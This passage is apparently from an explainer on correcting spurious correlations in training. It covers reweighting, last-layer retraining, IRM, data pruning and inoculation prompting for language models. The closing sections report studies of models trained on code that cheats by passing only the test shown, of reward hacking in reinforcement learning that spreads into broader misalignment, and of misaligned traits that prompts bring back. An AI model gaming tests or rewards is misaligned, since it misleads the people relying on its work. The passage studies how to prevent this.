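If the trial model used only the ground, it would misclassify exactly the 50 minority photographs, and λ = 19 would balance the groups. But if it also misclassified 100 blurred majority photographs, these would receive the same extra weight, and the ground would still agree with the animal in 74% of the weighted data, down from 95% before weighting.

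To choose how long to train the trial model and how large to make λ, developers in practice use a smaller set of examples with group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues tested several methods without those labels. On GRACE, an international collection of records from patients with acute heart disease, Just Train Twice did substantially worse than ordinary training. Their own method, MARLA, also gives more weight to examples the original model gets wrong, but it allows only a restricted correction to the model's final scores. It improved worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points on GRACE and by 6.1 points on a collection of intensive care records.

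### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the ground may still have learned the shape. In the earlier hand calculation, a cow on grass had a ground value of 3 and a shape value of 1, and training gave the ground three times as much weight. Suppose those two weights are the last layer of a network. A developer could reset them to zero and retrain them on equal numbers of cows and camels on each ground. The first change to each weight is proportional to the sum of label times input over the four groups:

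ground: 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0

shape: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

The weight on the ground stays at zero, and only the weight on the shape grows.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to large networks and called it deep feature reweighting (DFR). They trained a network as usual, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, reports that a dataset one quarter the size of the original training data was enough to match methods such as group DRO. Retraining the last layer can't create new features, so its success is good evidence that the network had already learned the intended cue during ordinary training but had given it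 too little weight.

The method helps little if the network never learned the intended cue. It also works better with new examples, because a network that has memorised its training photographs has almost no loss on them, so training on them again changes it little.

### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, to find features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them. It minimises the total loss across environments while requiring that the same last layer be the best possible one for each.

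The coloured digits from the work on gradient starvation show how this can exclude a shortcut. Colour matched the label for 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, and shape matched it for 75% of both. If a cue matches the label in a share p of cases, the logistic loss is lowest when the cue adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the score of the class it indicates.

| Cue | Best contribution in one part | Best contribution in the other |
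|---|---|---|
| Colour | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 |
| Shape | ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 | ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 |

No single weight on colour is best in both parts, so IRM has to drop colour and keep shape, even though colour is the more accurate cue in both.

This reasoning can easily fail. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both parts, its best contribution would have been 2.20 in each, and IRM would have kept it. If one incidental cue is weaker at the second hospital and another is stronger, a mixture of the two may also look stable. With a large network, IRM has the same difficulty as group DRO, because a model that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reduce in any environment, whichever cue it uses. IRM can also perform poorly on real data. In Gourabathina and colleagues' test on GRACE without group information, its worst-group accuracy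 was 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training.

### Removing the hardest examples

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a model, whereas Varun Mulchandani and Jung-Eun Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, remove a small number of the hardest ones. NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* describes a classifier that identifies dogs by their collars and then mistakes cats with collars for dogs. The network could use the ears and fur in most pictures, but Mulchandani and Kim hypothesize that noisy or ambiguous pictures are the most likely to force it to use something irrelevant, such as the collar. They found that only a handful of the examples containing an incidental cue caused most of the network's reliance on it.

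Mulchandani and Kim's method scores each example's difficulty from the model's behaviour during training, so nobody has to know what the cue is. The strength of the cue probably explains the apparent conflict with Just Train Twice. Mulchandani and Kim draw attention to weak cues, which are hard to detect in any single example. With a strong cue, such as the ground in the cow example, the hardest photographs are mostly from the minority. Removing the hardest 5% could delete all 50 minority photographs and leave a perfect association between ground and animal. The method also did well on earlier benchmarks with strong cues, where it is possible to tell which examples contain the cue, so a developer could presumably spare the minority.

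Fazla and Hashemi found that common difficulty scores can rate an ordinary bird as hard just because its background is unusual. To score bird and background separately, they first train a biased model, giving extra weight to the examples that are easiest for it, so that it learns mainly the incidental cue, here the background. They then freeze that model and train a second one, combining the two models' outputs so that the second learns what the incidental cue doesn't explain. The two models' losses serve as separate difficulty scores for background and bird. Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds, selected using these scores, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

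### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on data with plenty of minority examples, but Delzer and Bender compared five methods on data with very few of them. They built eight datasets of 1,000 pictures each, two from each of four sources. In one source, the intended cue was the brightness of a small square and the incidental cue was the brightness of the background. In four "symmetric" datasets, the incidental cue agreed with the class in 98% of pictures. In the four "asymmetric" ones, the incidental cue was evenly split in one class but had the rarer value in only 2% of the other. Each minority group had eight examples for training and two for choosing between models. A ninth dataset contained 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size naturally correlated with their stage of growth.

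Every method had to correct the same networks, which ordinary training had already biased. The comparison included group DRO, DFR and three methods based on explanations of what a network responds to.

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the incidental cue, then sets that component to the same value for every picture.
- RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on how much its output changes along that direction.
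- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the edited picture really belongs to the other class. If it doesn't, perhaps because only the background has changed, the picture joins the training data under its original label.

The first two columns below are averages of the results Delzer and Bender report for the nine datasets. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies. The last column gives results for one of these datasets, the asymmetric version of a collection of tissue slides from two hospitals.

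| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy, tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 75.4% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 75.1% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 75.4% |

An explanation-based method had the highest average group accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, and CFKD had it on six. CFKD creates the minority examples that the data lack, and it can work even when there are none, because the teacher supplies the missing information. But it needed the most computation of the methods, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why it failed on the tissue slides.

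The comparison favoured CFKD in some ways, and Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. A network trained on balanced data replaced the human teacher, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. DFR had to reuse training pictures, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly. On the follicles, DFR had 372 pictures, including some that the network got wrong, and reached 82.7%, against 83.9% for CFKD. With only about 150 test pictures, that difference means little.

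All the methods except CFKD needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Even then, a person usually had to outline the groups by hand. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

The shortage of minority examples also made it hard to choose each method's settings. On the follicle data, the P-ClArC settings that did best on the validation images scored 76.6% on the test set. Changing only how the method estimated the cue's direction would have raised the score to 81.1%.

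Earlier benchmarks give less reason to expect large gains from special methods. Delzer and Bender cite five, published between 2021 and 2024, which had mixed results and sometimes found that ordinary training matched or beat the best corrections. The original papers reported better results partly because each tended to use its own datasets, network designs and training procedures, and compared its method with only a few others. The 2026 results don't contradict these benchmarks. Delzer and Bender's networks started from random weights and trained on extremely biased data, so ordinary training left an unusually large fault for the special methods to correct.

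### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

When developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, a single answer can show both a trait they want and one they don't. In October 2025, two groups published a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and train on the unchanged answers. They leave out the instruction when the model is in use.

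In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would learn both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer with a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 99% with it. For the logistic loss, the push towards Spanish is proportional to one minus this probability, so the instruction reduces it from 0.999 to 0.01. This resembles gradient starvation, used here on purpose. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, little error is left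 to train the model to answer in Spanish generally.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing a spurious association in the training prompt keeps a model from learning it. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance had higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy in the best case. Instructions that named a different cue, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the developer has to know which association to name.

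In another experiment, they trained Qwen 2, a small open model, entirely on programming answers that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt. With two of the four instructions that asked for such cheating, the model later wrote more correct programs than before training. But none of these instructions had made the model cheat before training. The surprise explanation is therefore incomplete, unless the model learned to follow the instruction early in training.

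In the other cases examined, instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The effect of wording was still hard to predict. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers.

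Inoculation prompting has also worked in large-scale training. Models that learn to cheat for reward in production reinforcement learning can become misaligned in unrelated situations too. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%.

However, the unwanted trait remains and can become tied to prompts like those used in training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led a model to identify itself as Adolf Hitler in 31% of cases. After inoculation, it did so in nearly 100% of cases when the prompt included the inoculation instruction. When the prompt had no such instruction, inoculation reduced the share of misaligned answers from 11% to 6%. Results varied a lot between the two instructions the researchers tried.

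Prompts that don't ask for the trait can also bring it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts with the strongest effect produced internal activity most similar to that of the inoculation prompt. Using an invented token instead of ordinary words didn't solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), all three test prompts raised misalignment even though none contained the token. A variant called stratified inoculation prompting seems to reduce this effect. In all 36 comparisons in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), prompts that didn't ask for the trait produced less of it with this variant than with ordinary inoculation.

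Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a small set of added weights. They train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, freeze them, and attach them while a second set learns from the mixed data. Only the second set remains in the finished model. As in Fazla and Hashemi's frozen biased model, a fixed component accounts for the unwanted pattern, so the part being trained is under less pressure to learn it.

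This method also works for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model did not know. An instruction could not make the model use the cipher, so ordinary inoculation failed to stop the model from learning it. With the added weights, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine experiments, the simplest version of the method strongly suppressed unwanted traits, and fewer prompts could bring them back. But it preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, and the results varied too much between experiments to show how large the overall improvement is.
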